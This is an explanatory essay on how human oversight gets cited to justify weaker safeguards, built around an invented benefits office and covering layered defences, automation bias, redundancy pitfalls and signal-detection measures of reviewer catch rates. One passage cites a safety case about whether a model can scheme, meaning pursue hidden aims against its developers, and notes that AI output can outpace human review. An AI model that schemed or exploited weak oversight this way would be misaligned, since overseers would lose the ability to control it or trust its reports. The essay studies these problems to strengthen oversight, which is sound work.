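# Human oversight as a reason for weaker safeguards: when a human check can replace other protections

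## Layered protection and the human check

Human oversight means having people watch what an automated system does and step in when it goes wrong. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as deliberate human activity that aims to mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. They treat it as one part of risk management because it cannot deal with every risk alone. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, to address the risks that remain after technical safeguards. A human check is any single point at which an organisation expects a person to notice and stop a system's error.

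Once a human check exists, people rely on it when deciding what other protections are needed. A buyer accepts a less thorough test report because staff will look at each result. An engineer leaves out an automatic cut-off because an operator sits at the panel, or a legislator exempts a system that only makes recommendations. This reliance is sometimes justified, because a person with time and the right information can catch problems that no test anticipated. But the reasoning works only if the person stops the errors that the missing safeguard would have stopped, and assigning someone to the check doesn't show that they will.

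### Barriers with holes in them

A protection layer is one of several safeguards between an error and the harm it could cause. Defence in depth means using several layers so that the failure of one does not lead to harm. Nuclear engineers have worked out this idea in unusual detail. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, sets out five levels. The first is careful design and construction, which prevents faults. The second is control and surveillance systems, which detect faults that still arise and bring the plant back to normal. If those systems fail, the third level, engineered safety features, contains the accidents that the designers planned for. At the fourth level, staff manage a severe accident with whatever equipment they have. The fifth is the off-site emergency response.

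In this scheme, automatic systems handle at least the first phase of a reactor accident, to keep human failure from affecting the response. Operators become vital later, when events no longer follow the plan and, because most reactor accidents develop slowly, there is time to work out what is happening.

The scheme depends on independence, meaning that the failure of one layer does not make the failure of another more likely. A fire can start an accident and also disable the equipment meant to stop it, so plants keep their redundant systems physically apart. The IAEA group also points out that when there are several independent levels, each needs only moderate reliability, and engineers can observe moderate failure rates in ordinary operating records. A single layer that must almost never fail would give them almost no failures to count. Under the same principles, the presence of other layers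 does not justify running a plant with one of them missing.

The best-known picture of layered protection comes from the psychologist James Reason (2000), in *Human error*, a short article for doctors. Some defences are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, some rely on people, such as anaesthetists and pilots, and some rely on procedures. Each is like a slice of Swiss cheese, except that its holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but harm occurs when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and let a hazard through.

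Reason attributed the holes to two causes, active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are slips, mistakes and violations by people in direct contact with the system, and their effect is usually short. Latent conditions come from decisions by designers, procedure writers and managers, and can lie dormant for years. He listed time pressure, understaffing, fatigue and inexperience among their effects. Both causes can weaken a human check. If a reviewer approves a bad decision while rushing to meet a manager's daily quota, the approval is an active failure and the quota is a latent condition.

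It is not obvious that a person counts as a slice in the Swiss cheese model. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, surveyed 85 people, most of them in health care quality and policy, who said they knew the model well. About 72% took a slice to be a barrier that protects patients, and only 14 of the 85 thought it could stand for a health care professional. Perneger first marked that answer as wrong, then reclassified it as ambiguous after other experts advised that a professional can be a barrier if the role is primarily to prevent errors or harm. The sample was small and self-selected, but the experts' criterion is useful. A clerk whose main job is to clear a queue, but who is also expected to spot mistakes, meets it poorly.

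AI developers have also adopted layered protection. In an update on technical safeguards, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) includes its own Swiss cheese diagram and describes current techniques for managing AI risk as all flawed but much stronger in combination. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains that combining several techniques, each meant to suffice by itself, can greatly reduce the probability of failure. But the paper's subtitle asks whether the techniques fail independently or share the same failures.

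The same condition applies when people are paired with machines. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that even an AI agent of modest accuracy can substantially reduce the overall chance of failure when human and AI errors are only weakly correlated. This is a good argument for adding an AI that audits a person's work as an extra layer, but not for removing another safeguard because a person is present.

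### Approving, monitoring and reviewing

"Human oversight" covers several different jobs. The European Union's *AI Ethics Guidelines* list three approaches: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. In common usage, a person in the loop approves each output before it takes effect. A person on the loop watches the system run and can intervene. A person in command, or "over the loop", reviews overall performance, such as error rates and complaints over a quarter, and can have the system changed or withdrawn.

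People in these jobs catch different problems. Someone who approves each output has a chance to stop every error, while someone who monitors can stop only the errors they notice in time. Someone who reviews overall performance is too late to correct the case at hand, but may find a pattern, such as worse decisions for one group of people, that no one reading single files would notice. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight in a similar way, using examples from a hospital. A radiologist corrects one AI-written report, a system designer tracks whether the model's accuracy drifts over many cases, and a compliance officer uses patients' reports to order retraining. They argue that effective oversight often needs all of these people. An organisation that cites its quarterly review as the reason for dropping case-by-case approval has therefore replaced one kind of protection with another.

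An overseer in any role has to monitor and intervene, and Gaube and colleagues break these two tasks into conditions. The relevant information must reach the overseer, who must notice it and interpret it correctly. The overseer must then have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that would help must be available. If any of these conditions is not met, the check is only nominal. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls such arrangements "fictional human oversight" and recommends explicit tests of reviewing power, including minimum review budgets for safety-critical decisions.

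The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, describes a real case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Client advisors had the authority to override the algorithm, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override it. In some offices, local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

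### A benefits office with two systems on offer

Suppose, in an invented case close to the Polish one, that a benefits office decides 100,000 claims a year and wants to automate the work. It can buy a well-tested system that gets 1% of claims wrong, or a cheaper one that gets 5% wrong. Staff will review the output before decisions go out. Before review, the first system would produce 1,000 wrong decisions a year and the second 5,000. Each would either refuse someone money they were owed or pay someone money the office will later want back. The supplier of the cheaper system argues that the reviewers will correct the extra 4,000 errors.

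If the office accepts the argument, it gives the reviewers credit, meaning that it assumes the risk is lower because a human check exists. A regulator also gives credit when it waives a duty for that reason. Substitution means using the credit to weaken, omit or postpone another safeguard, here by buying the 5% system or skipping a trial run. An office can give credit without substitution, for example if it assumes its reviewers will catch many errors but still buys the better system. Crowding out happens when other safeguards weaken without anyone deciding to weaken them. The EDPS warns, for example, that organisations may give thorough testing a lower priority because they assume that human checks will pick up any deficiencies.

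The credit the reviewers deserve depends on their catch rate, the share of the system's harmful errors that they stop in time. If the system makes 100 harmful errors and the reviewers stop 60, the catch rate is 60%. The residual error rate is the share of all cases in which a harmful error remains after every layer has acted, so it measures the risk that claimants face.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and to miss or discount evidence against it, lowers the catch rate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example from India, where ration shops check fingerprints before handing out subsidised food. The scanners fail on labourers whose fingerprints have worn away, and an operator shows automation bias by treating the machine's rejection as final. Incentives can also lower the catch rate, even when reviewers don't trust the machine too much.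 Under Robodebt, the Australian scheme that matched tax records against welfare recipients' reported income from 2016 to 2019, staff were formally responsible for reviewing the debt notices. According to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, under performance targets that rewarded volume.

In the benefits office, independence means that the reviewer is no more likely to be fooled by a claim that fooled the system than by any other claim. This is hard to achieve, because a confusing set of payslips may mislead both, and the reviewer usually reads the system's answer first. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on software that AI models write and test, treats a person's independence from a machine as a property of the pair that erodes with exposure and needs to be protected by design. One way to protect it is to make the reviewer form a judgement before seeing the system's answer,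 but the office would then lose much of the time it hoped to save.

The office could also set a minimum standard that a system must meet without the human check. If it decided, for example, that no system may be wrong in more than 2% of claims before review, it would have to reject the cheaper system, however good the reviewers were.

If no minimum standard applies, the office has to ask what share of the cheaper system's errors its staff would need to stop to leave claimants no worse off, and whether staff stop that many at their actual working pace. It also has to decide whether to compare the cheaper system with reviewers to the better system alone or to the better system with the same reviewers. The cheaper system may look respectable in the first comparison and much less so in the second.

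### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

There has long been reason to doubt that people are good at checking machines that have taken over their work. In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers may see the operators of an industrial process plant as unreliable and try to remove them from the system, yet still leave them the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. The operators then have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

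Taking over is hard, partly because skill fades without use. A formerly expert operator may handle the controls like a beginner after a long time spent only watching. Knowledge of the process fades too, since people recall most easily what they use often. The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant, which manual operators used to build by arriving 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. The fault that forces a takeover will probably also call for unusual actions, which require more skill than average.

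Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, but then someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Her more serious objection was that operators must check a computer that was installed because it does the job better than they do, which she called "an impossible task". Nobody can follow a fast computer's decisions step by step in real time, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

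Bainbridge drew her examples from process plants and flight decks, where minutes or seconds count, and she concluded that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. An office reviewer with the claimant's file open and an hour to spend is in a far better position than the operators she described, though much of that advantage disappears if the reviewer has two hundred files a day. The loss of skill applies more directly to an office. The first reviewers will be caseworkers who used to decide claims themselves, but their successors may only ever have checked a machine's decisions. Bainbridge reported the same concern about the plants of her day, which relied on the skills of former manual operators.

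Bainbridge also saw that the problem gets worse as the automation improves. Reviewers of the 5% system would see a wrong decision about once in twenty files, and reviewers of the 1% system about once in a hundred, so the better system gives them less practice at finding errors. She thought it would be a mistake to make the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends the milder step of exposing reviewers to seeded errors to keep them vigilant. Either way, the office has to spend money on its reviewers. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, and a buyer who chose the cheaper system to save money is unlikely to have budgeted for it.

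### Who has to decide

Developers face the decision first, when they choose how much to test and which automatic safeguards to build. Buyers such as the benefits office face it next.

Safety assessors usually see human oversight offered as a reason for weaker safeguards in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use. Google DeepMind wrote one to show that a model lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against its developers' wishes. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) lists outside reviewers' objections, including "unjustified reliance on human oversight". The reviewers found that the case did not adequately specify what the oversight would involve in practice. They also rejected its comparison between AI systems and human employees as weak, because AI systems act faster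 and at greater scale, are more likely to fail in the same way at the same time, and may produce more output than people can realistically review.

Regulators and legislators make the decision for whole classes of systems. The EDPS holds that oversight should complement a system's weaknesses and not compensate for them. It cautions that rules built on simple assumptions about oversight can leave developers and users with unclear duties. In a later checklist, the EDPS (2026) asks for more formal and fail-safe oversight where a system puts people's rights at high risk, and accepts lighter arrangements elsewhere.

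The developer, the buyer and the legislator rarely have the same evidence. The developer may know the system's error rate but have never met the staff who will check it. The buyer knows the staff and their workload, but often has only the supplier's claim about the error rate. A legislator has to write the rule before the system has been built or the reviewers hired.

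## How to recognise a human check that is replacing another safeguard

Organisations rarely write down that they left out a safeguard because a person would be watching. An assessor is more likely to find a short test plan in one document and a sentence about human review in another, with nothing to connect them.

### The deletion test

One way to tell whether a human check is replacing another safeguard is to remove the check on paper. The assessor collects the documents that justify the system, such as the purchase file, test report, risk assessment and legal advice, and strikes out every passage that relies on someone to notice or stop an error. The assessor then asks what the people who signed the file would need added before they would sign it again. A useful answer names a particular requirement, test or device. If the managers of the benefits office would no longer buy the system that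 gets 5% of claims wrong, and would either pay for the one that gets 1% wrong or insist on a trial run, then the reviewers are replacing the better system or the trial.

Sometimes removing the human check would not require restoring any other safeguard. If the office had bought the 1% system and run the full trial anyway, its reviewers would be an extra layer rather than a substitute. In other cases nobody can say what would have to be restored, because nobody ever considered another safeguard. That is more worrying than an ordinary substitution, since the person is the only protection and the organisation has never compared them with an alternative.

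The assessor also has to strike out phrases that bring in a person indirectly, such as "decision support", "advisory output" and "the final decision rests with the caseworker", which all assume someone would reject a bad answer. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Humanwashing*, a critique of the phrase "human in the loop". A 2023 British government white paper contrasts a chatbot that needs little oversight with a healthcare triage system that makes recommendations to a human. They read the contrast as implying that the human provides the reassurance. Without that human, a reader would want to know how often the triage system is wrong.

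A positive result means that the organisation traded one safeguard for another. It may still have been a good trade.

### Five forms of substitution

A human check can exempt a system from a rule. For example, some rights under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation cover only decisions based "solely on automated processing", so an office that adds a human reviewer may avoid the corresponding duties.

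An engineer who expects the operator to recover from a failure may give that failure a lower hazard rating, which permits a simpler design. This happened with a flight-control function on Boeing's 737 MAX. An organisation may instead remove a technical safeguard or switch it off. When Uber's self-driving software was in control of a Volvo, the company disabled the car's own safety features and relied on a safety driver to brake.

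A human check can also be used to justify a lower standard of accuracy or testing, as in the benefits office that buys the 5% system. Wilson and colleagues quote Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, who calls oversight policies a loophole that lets agencies adopt flawed algorithms.

Finally, the organisation can shift the blame to the operator. In 2015 Tesla proposed that drivers approve each automated lane change by clicking the turn signal, which would make the manoeuvre the driver's own decision.

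One decision can take several of these forms. The benefits office might lower its accuracy standard, claim a legal exemption and make its caseworkers answer for the mistakes. Unlike the other forms, moving the blame doesn't immediately remove a test or device. But a company has less reason to prevent its system's failures if someone else will be held responsible for them.

### Moral crumple zones

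Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame despite having had only limited control, and this protects the technology.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Two days earlier, a worker had left other valves closed after a test, and no indicator in the control room showed that they were closed. The operators had to infer the water level from a misleading reading, concluded that too much water was flowing, and shut off the emergency pumps. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant and recommended better control-room design, but also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident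 "except for human failures". Newspapers mostly blamed the operators.

Elish's account of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people, links blame to the forms of substitution described earlier. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft, which crashed in under four and a half minutes. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring highly automated Airbuses. Under the certification standard that Elish cites, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard the autopilot had not malfunctioned, so only the pilots were left to blame. Any standard that counts a human takeover as a safeguard will likewise place the failure on the human if the takeover goes badly.

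Operators do not always take the blame. In the mid-1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses, and most of the blame went to the manufacturer. Elish suggests this was because the technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to its maker. Her article is about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States. It does not examine legal liability in detail or estimate how often crumple zones occur. She also accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall. Her cases still give good reason to compare what a contract or manual makes the operator responsible for with what that operator can see and do in the time available.

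### How safeguards weaken without a decision

The deletion test works less well on crowding out, because nobody decided to weaken a safeguard. Suppose the supplier's testers know that staff will review every claim, so they skip unusual households when time runs short. The reviewers know that the supplier has tested the system, so they concentrate on the claims it flags as doubtful. Both groups are acting reasonably, but if the system gives a wrong answer with high confidence on an unusual household's claim, that claim gets very little attention from either group.

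After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the United States to post more guards at its nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that redundancy, or having more than one component or person able to do a job, can reduce safety in three ways.

An added component can fail in a way that also disables the others, which engineers call a common-mode failure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces Sagan's illustration, in which 40% of jet engine failures also destroy the other engines, for instance through fire. Suppose each engine has a 10% chance of failing, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic and far too high in practice, and the aircraft can fly on one. With a single engine, the chance of a crash is 10%. A second engine reduces it to about 8%, compared with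 1% if the engines failed independently. A third raises it to between 11% and 12%, because it adds another chance of fire and little further benefit as a spare. According to Sagan, Boeing used this kind of analysis when it chose two engines for the 777. A person with authority over other safeguards can also be a common-mode risk. The operators at Three Mile Island, for example, were able to switch off the pumps that would have cooled the core.

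People also do less when they believe others will do the work. Sagan calls this social shirking, and thinks engineers overlook it because mechanical parts are unaware of each other. The design writer Don Norman gives an example in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, although more than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman suspects that the reviewers missed the error partly because there were so many of them. That is plausible, but one crash isn't enough to establish it.

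The harm from shirking depends on how strong it is, as Bunn (2004) pointed out in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan. In Sagan's model, a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. In Bunn's model, each additional guard reduces colleagues' effectiveness to 85% of its previous level. If one effective guard is enough to stop an attack, Sagan's force does best with two guards, at 84%, while Bunn's reaches about 92% with five and then declines slowly. There was no public data to show which model was more accurate. Bunn recommended collecting some from mock attacks, though he recognised that guards who know they are being tested may shirk less than usual. Reviewers may also shirk less during an audit they know about in advance.

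Bunn also thought it matters how an organisation adds people. Guards may be tired from longer shifts, or poorly trained because the site hired them in a hurry. But a larger force can put two people on a critical task, which makes it harder for one disloyal guard to cause a disaster. Similarly, an office that adds reviewers could use them to give each file more time, or just to process more files.

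Sagan's last mechanism is overcompensation, in which people run greater risks because they feel well protected. He cites research finding that child-resistant caps on aspirin bottles led to more poisonings, because parents left the bottles out of the medicine cabinet. His main case is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. The night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, worried that cold weather would stop a rubber O-ring from sealing a joint properly. Four senior managers at first supported a delay. In Sagan's account, they changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that a second O-ring sat behind the first, but the cold affected both rings.

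If Sagan is right, this substitution was made in a single conversation, and the objection was dropped because there was a backup. Many people instead blame pressure to launch on schedule, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan has argued that NASA's procedures had gradually made dangerous signs seem acceptable.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan tested the three mechanisms in a computer simulation of a guard force. As the force grew, infiltrators among the guards (a common-mode failure) eventually made security worse, and shirking added to the damage. Overcompensation alone did not reduce security, but it left the system more exposed to common-mode failures. The simulation starts from Sagan's assumptions, so it checks his reasoning but gives little evidence of how often real sites have these problems. In *Redundancy in Designs*, Yellman (2006) thought that Sagan had overemphasised the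 pitfalls.

### Why nobody notices

When a system has several defences, a breach in one of them usually has no visible effect. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, concluded that these defences are therefore likely to degenerate over time if pressure to cut costs dominates. Whether a shortcut is safe depends on what other people have already done to the remaining defences, which the person taking it normally can't see. Rasmussen traced the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge to decisions about the ship, harbours, cargo, passengers and timetable. Different people had made these decisions at different times, each trying to be cost-effective in their own department.

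The same thing could happen in the benefits office even if it bought the better system. If the reviewers stop 60% of that system's 1,000 wrong decisions a year, 400 get through. If the reviewers gradually stop reading the files, the number rises to 1,000, which is still only 1% of claims, and the managers may not notice. If a faulty update then raises the system's error rate to 5%, 5,000 wrong decisions get through, compared with 2,000 if the reviewers had kept reading. Investigators would probably find the faulty update quickly, but they might never ask when the reviewers stopped reading.

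Good reviewers can also hide a problem. If they catch most of the extra errors after an update, complaints stay low and the supplier has little reason to look for the fault. Rasmussen's general advice was to make the boundaries of safe operation visible to the people working near them. The office would do this by counting the system's errors before review and the errors that remain after it. A change in either layer would then show up even while the other compensates for it.

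### The dispute over risk compensation

Rasmussen also doubted that wider safety margins always make people safer, because people may adapt and use up the margin. This adaptation is called risk compensation, and economists have argued about its size since Sam Peltzman's 1975 paper on car safety. Peltzman found that the 1966 American regulations requiring seat belts and other devices had led to more accidents, but these tended to be less harmful, so the number of driver deaths did not change.

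In a later interview, Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman calls his seat-belt research "a primitive piece of work" but defends the idea behind it. He says critics accept the theory of an offsetting response and disagree only about its size in particular cases. But *Give PrEP a chance* (2019), an article on HIV prevention, describes his results as since disproven and questions whether risk compensation is a valid framework.

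Later evidence gives little support to the idea that people always cancel out a safety measure. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav (2003) used data on seat belt use from every American jurisdiction. They found that belts reduced traffic deaths overall, though by significantly less than the official estimate, and found no significant support for the theory that drivers compensate by driving less carefully. A smaller benefit than officials estimated therefore doesn't prove that people are offsetting the measure.

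Other studies do find a change in behaviour. Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021) used phone location data in *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* and found that Americans under mask orders spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes at home on average and went to restaurants more. The effect on transmission was unclear. Research on cycle helmets is also mixed, according to *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (2023). Some studies found that men rode faster with a helmet on, while a meta-analysis found that helmets reduced injuries and found limited evidence of negative effects.

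An assessor should therefore ask how much the other safeguards have weakened before concluding that this has cancelled the benefit of a human check. In the benefits office, suppose reviewers stop 60% of errors, but testing becomes less thorough and the system's error rate rises from 1%. The rise would reduce the benefit of having reviewers, but claimants would still be better off than with the original testing and no reviewers, as long as the error rate stayed below 2.5%.

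The car studies are also an uncertain guide to how organisations behave. A driver who speeds because of a seat belt still risks being hurt in a crash, but when a manager cuts testing because of a human check, the office saves money and the claimants bear the risk. I expect the temptation to offset an added safeguard to be stronger in the office, though none of these studies measured that.

### Humanwashing

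Wilson and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that the human check may exist mainly in words. They use "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for language that makes a system look as good as possible by mentioning a human without explaining what that human achieves.

Wilson and colleagues base their argument on two meanings of "loop". In a control loop, sensors send information in and instructions go back to the machinery, so a person in the loop changes what happens. Someone whose colleagues keep them "in the loop" merely receives information, and normally doesn't have to act on it. A supplier can use the phrase in the second sense while a buyer understands it in the first. Wilson and colleagues would rather know whether the machine acts unless someone stops it, or waits until someone tells it to act, and whether the person forms a view before or after seeing the machine's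 suggestion.

They recommend asking first whether the human helps train the system or takes part in its actual decisions, because feedback that improves a model is not oversight of its output. If the human takes part in decisions, the next questions are what effect this has and what evidence supports it. They consider a human with no evident effect likely to be humanwashing. That seems a little too quick, since an office may have useful reviewers and never have measured their effect, but the missing evidence is a good reason to withhold credit until someone measures it. The paper is an argument about language and doesn't estimate how common humanwashing is, though they plan surveys and workplace observation to find out what these reviewers do.

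### Documents and interview questions

The signs differ depending on how the human check replaces the other safeguard. Earlier drafts are especially useful, because they may show that the same revision removed a requirement and added a paragraph about human review.

| What to look for | Documents to compare | Questions to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption from a rule | Legal advice; records of what reviewers changed | Which duties would apply if the system acted alone? How often do reviewers overrule it? |
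| Lower hazard rating | Hazard analysis; training and simulator records | What rating would this failure get if nobody responded? Who has timed the response? |
| Safeguard removed or switched off | Design changes; configuration settings | Who switched it off, and what did they expect to do its job? |
| Lower standard of accuracy or testing | Drafts of the tender; test plans and waivers | Would you accept this error rate if nobody reviewed the output? |
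| Blame moved to the operator | Contracts; manuals; incident reports | What could the operator have seen and done in time? What changed after the last incident, apart from training? |
| Crowding out | Test budgets, staffing and error rates over several years | Which errors do you expect someone else to catch? |
| Humanwashing | Marketing material; the reviewers' actual instructions | What has the reviewer stopped recently, and how do you know? |

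It is best to ask developers and reviewers separately about crowding out. If the developers say reviewers will catch a certain kind of error, and the reviewers say testing must have dealt with it, the assessor has found a gap that would not appear in either group's documents.

Interviews should also cover what people do when the check gets in the way of their work. Norman calls this the "dedicated worker" problem and adds it to Sagan's list. If a locked door slows people down, the most committed staff will prop it open, and if passwords are too hard to remember, they will write them down. A caseworker who approves files in batches to get payments out before the weekend may be working around the check for the same reason. Managers may not know about it, so the assessor needs to talk to the caseworker as well, preferably without the manager present.

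## How to measure the errors a reviewer catches

After establishing that a human check has replaced another safeguard, an assessor needs to find out how many errors the check stops. Most organisations already record how often reviewers agree with the system, how many decisions they overturn and how many final decisions are right. None of these figures gives the catch rate, which counts only the cases in which the system was wrong.

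Suppose two teams at the benefits office each review the cheaper system's decisions on 100,000 claims, and 5,000 of those decisions are wrong. Each team overturns 4,000 decisions, and whenever it overturns a wrong one, it replaces it with the right one.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions overturned | 3,500 | 500 |
| Right decisions overturned | 500 | 3,500 |
| Agreement with the system | 96% | 96% |
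| Catch rate | 70% | 10% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 2,000 | 8,000 |

A manager who looked only at agreement or the number of overrides could not tell the teams apart, even though Team B leaves claimants with more wrong decisions than the 5,000 they would have faced without review.

Overall accuracy would distinguish these two teams, but it mostly reflects the quality of the system. Reviewers who approved every file without opening it would still get 95% of decisions right, or 99% with the better system.

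Published results can mislead in the same way. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without an AI model. They lost accuracy by adopting a wrong AI answer in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 observations, so the 12 are 10% of those in which it could have misled them. That is still a good result for human review, though it doesn't establish a catch rate of 90%, because the pathologists may have got some of the other 108 wrong with or without the AI.

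### What a low override rate can mean

In the Polish profiling scheme, advisors could move a jobseeker out of the category that the algorithm had chosen. Suppose the advisors in one office did this for 1% of jobseekers (an invented figure). They could have corrected every error if the algorithm had misclassified 1% of people, but at most one error in twenty if it had misclassified 20%.

In general, the catch rate cannot be higher than the override rate divided by the system's error rate. A low override rate can therefore show that a check is poor, but only if someone knows how often the system is wrong. A high override rate is very weak evidence that a check is good, as Team B shows.

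The EDPS's account of the Polish offices gives reason to suspect that the check was poor, but the causes it lists call for different remedies. An advisor with too many clients may not notice that a category is wrong. More training would not help an advisor who does notice but whose manager prohibits overrides.

Another of the EDPS's examples has the same ambiguity. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using a tool called HART to rate suspects' risk of reoffending, and officers frequently followed its ratings. The EDPS calls this a classic case of automation bias, and it may have been, but officers would also have frequently agreed with a tool that was usually right.

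An auditor could have learned more in Poland by drawing a random sample of files and asking experienced advisors to choose a category without seeing the algorithm's choice. Even then, it would not always have been clear whether the advisors or the algorithm was right. The category determined how much help a person received, so whether that person later found work is poor evidence of whether the category was correct. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that some things overseers should protect, such as fairness, have no single agreed definition to test against. In such cases the organisation has to write down what it counts as an error before anyone can measure how many its reviewers catch.

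### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure separately how well people can tell two things apart and how readily they raise the alarm. When a reviewer overturns a decision, it counts as a hit if the decision was wrong and a false alarm if it was right. The hit rate equals the catch rate if the correction is right and comes in time.

In the standard model, each file arouses some degree of suspicion. For files that the system decided correctly, suspicion follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For files that it got wrong, the curve has the same shape but a higher mean, called d′ ("d-prime"). The larger d′ is, the better the reviewer can tell wrong decisions from right ones. The reviewer overturns any file whose suspicion exceeds a threshold, t. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then:

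hit rate = Φ(d′ − t)

false alarm rate = Φ(−t)

A manager who tells reviewers to be more suspicious lowers their threshold, which raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Improving one rate without worsening the other requires a higher d′, which can come from better information, more skill or more time.

False alarms matter a great deal when most decisions are right. To match the system that gets 1% of claims wrong, reviewers of the 5% system must bring 5,000 errors down to 1,000. If they never overturn a right decision, they need to catch 80% of the errors. If they wrongly overturn 1% of the 95,000 right decisions, they create 950 new errors and need to catch 99% of the original ones.

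Rare errors also push the threshold up. If a share p of the files is wrong, and the reviewer wants to make as few mistakes of either kind as possible, the best threshold is d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2, the formula gives these results:

| Share of files that are wrong | Best threshold | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 5% | 2.5 | 32% | 0.7% |
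| 1% | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |

The reviewer in the bottom row is as skilled as the one in the top row. But when errors are rare, most files that look suspicious are fine, and a reviewer who keeps finding this out will start to let them through. Real reviewers don't work out a formula, and their thresholds may differ from the formula's, but rare errors also push them toward letting more suspicious files through.

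A catch rate from a test full of errors doesn't carry over to ordinary work. Researchers often enrich their samples with the cases they want reviewers to catch, because they would otherwise need thousands. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) gave radiologists a set of mammograms in which half the women had cancer, a far higher share than in real screening, to study how this affects them.

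An office can offset the effect by making clear that a missed error is worse than a needless query. If the reviewer of the 5% system treats a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold falls to 1.3 and the catch rate rises to 75%. The false alarm rate also rises, to about 9%, so the reviewer wrongly flags nearly 9,000 correct decisions a year. Reversing all of them would be disastrous, but sending them to a colleague for a second look could be acceptable.

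Time pressure works mainly by lowering d′. A reviewer with two hundred files in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, and may never reach the payslip that would have revealed the error. If haste cuts d′ from 2 to 1, a reviewer of the 5% system who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should overturn almost nothing, and will catch fewer than 1% of the errors. Approving nearly everything can therefore be a reasonable response to a heavy workload. Staff may also skip files. If they open only half, chosen at random, they cannot catch more than about half the errors. The sizes of these effects depend on the invented inputs, so an office has to measure them for itself.

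### Radiologists and recruiters with bad advice

The best-known measurement of how wrong advice affects experts is in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting what a breast image shows. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

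| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is effectively the catch rate. Even the most experienced group missed more than half the planted errors. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that made the findings look more serious than they were.

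*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying these figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated and was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. A real product with that error rate would probably not stay in use for long. The experiment also compared readings made with good and bad suggestions but included no unaided readings, so the radiologists may have got some of the missed cases wrong anyway.

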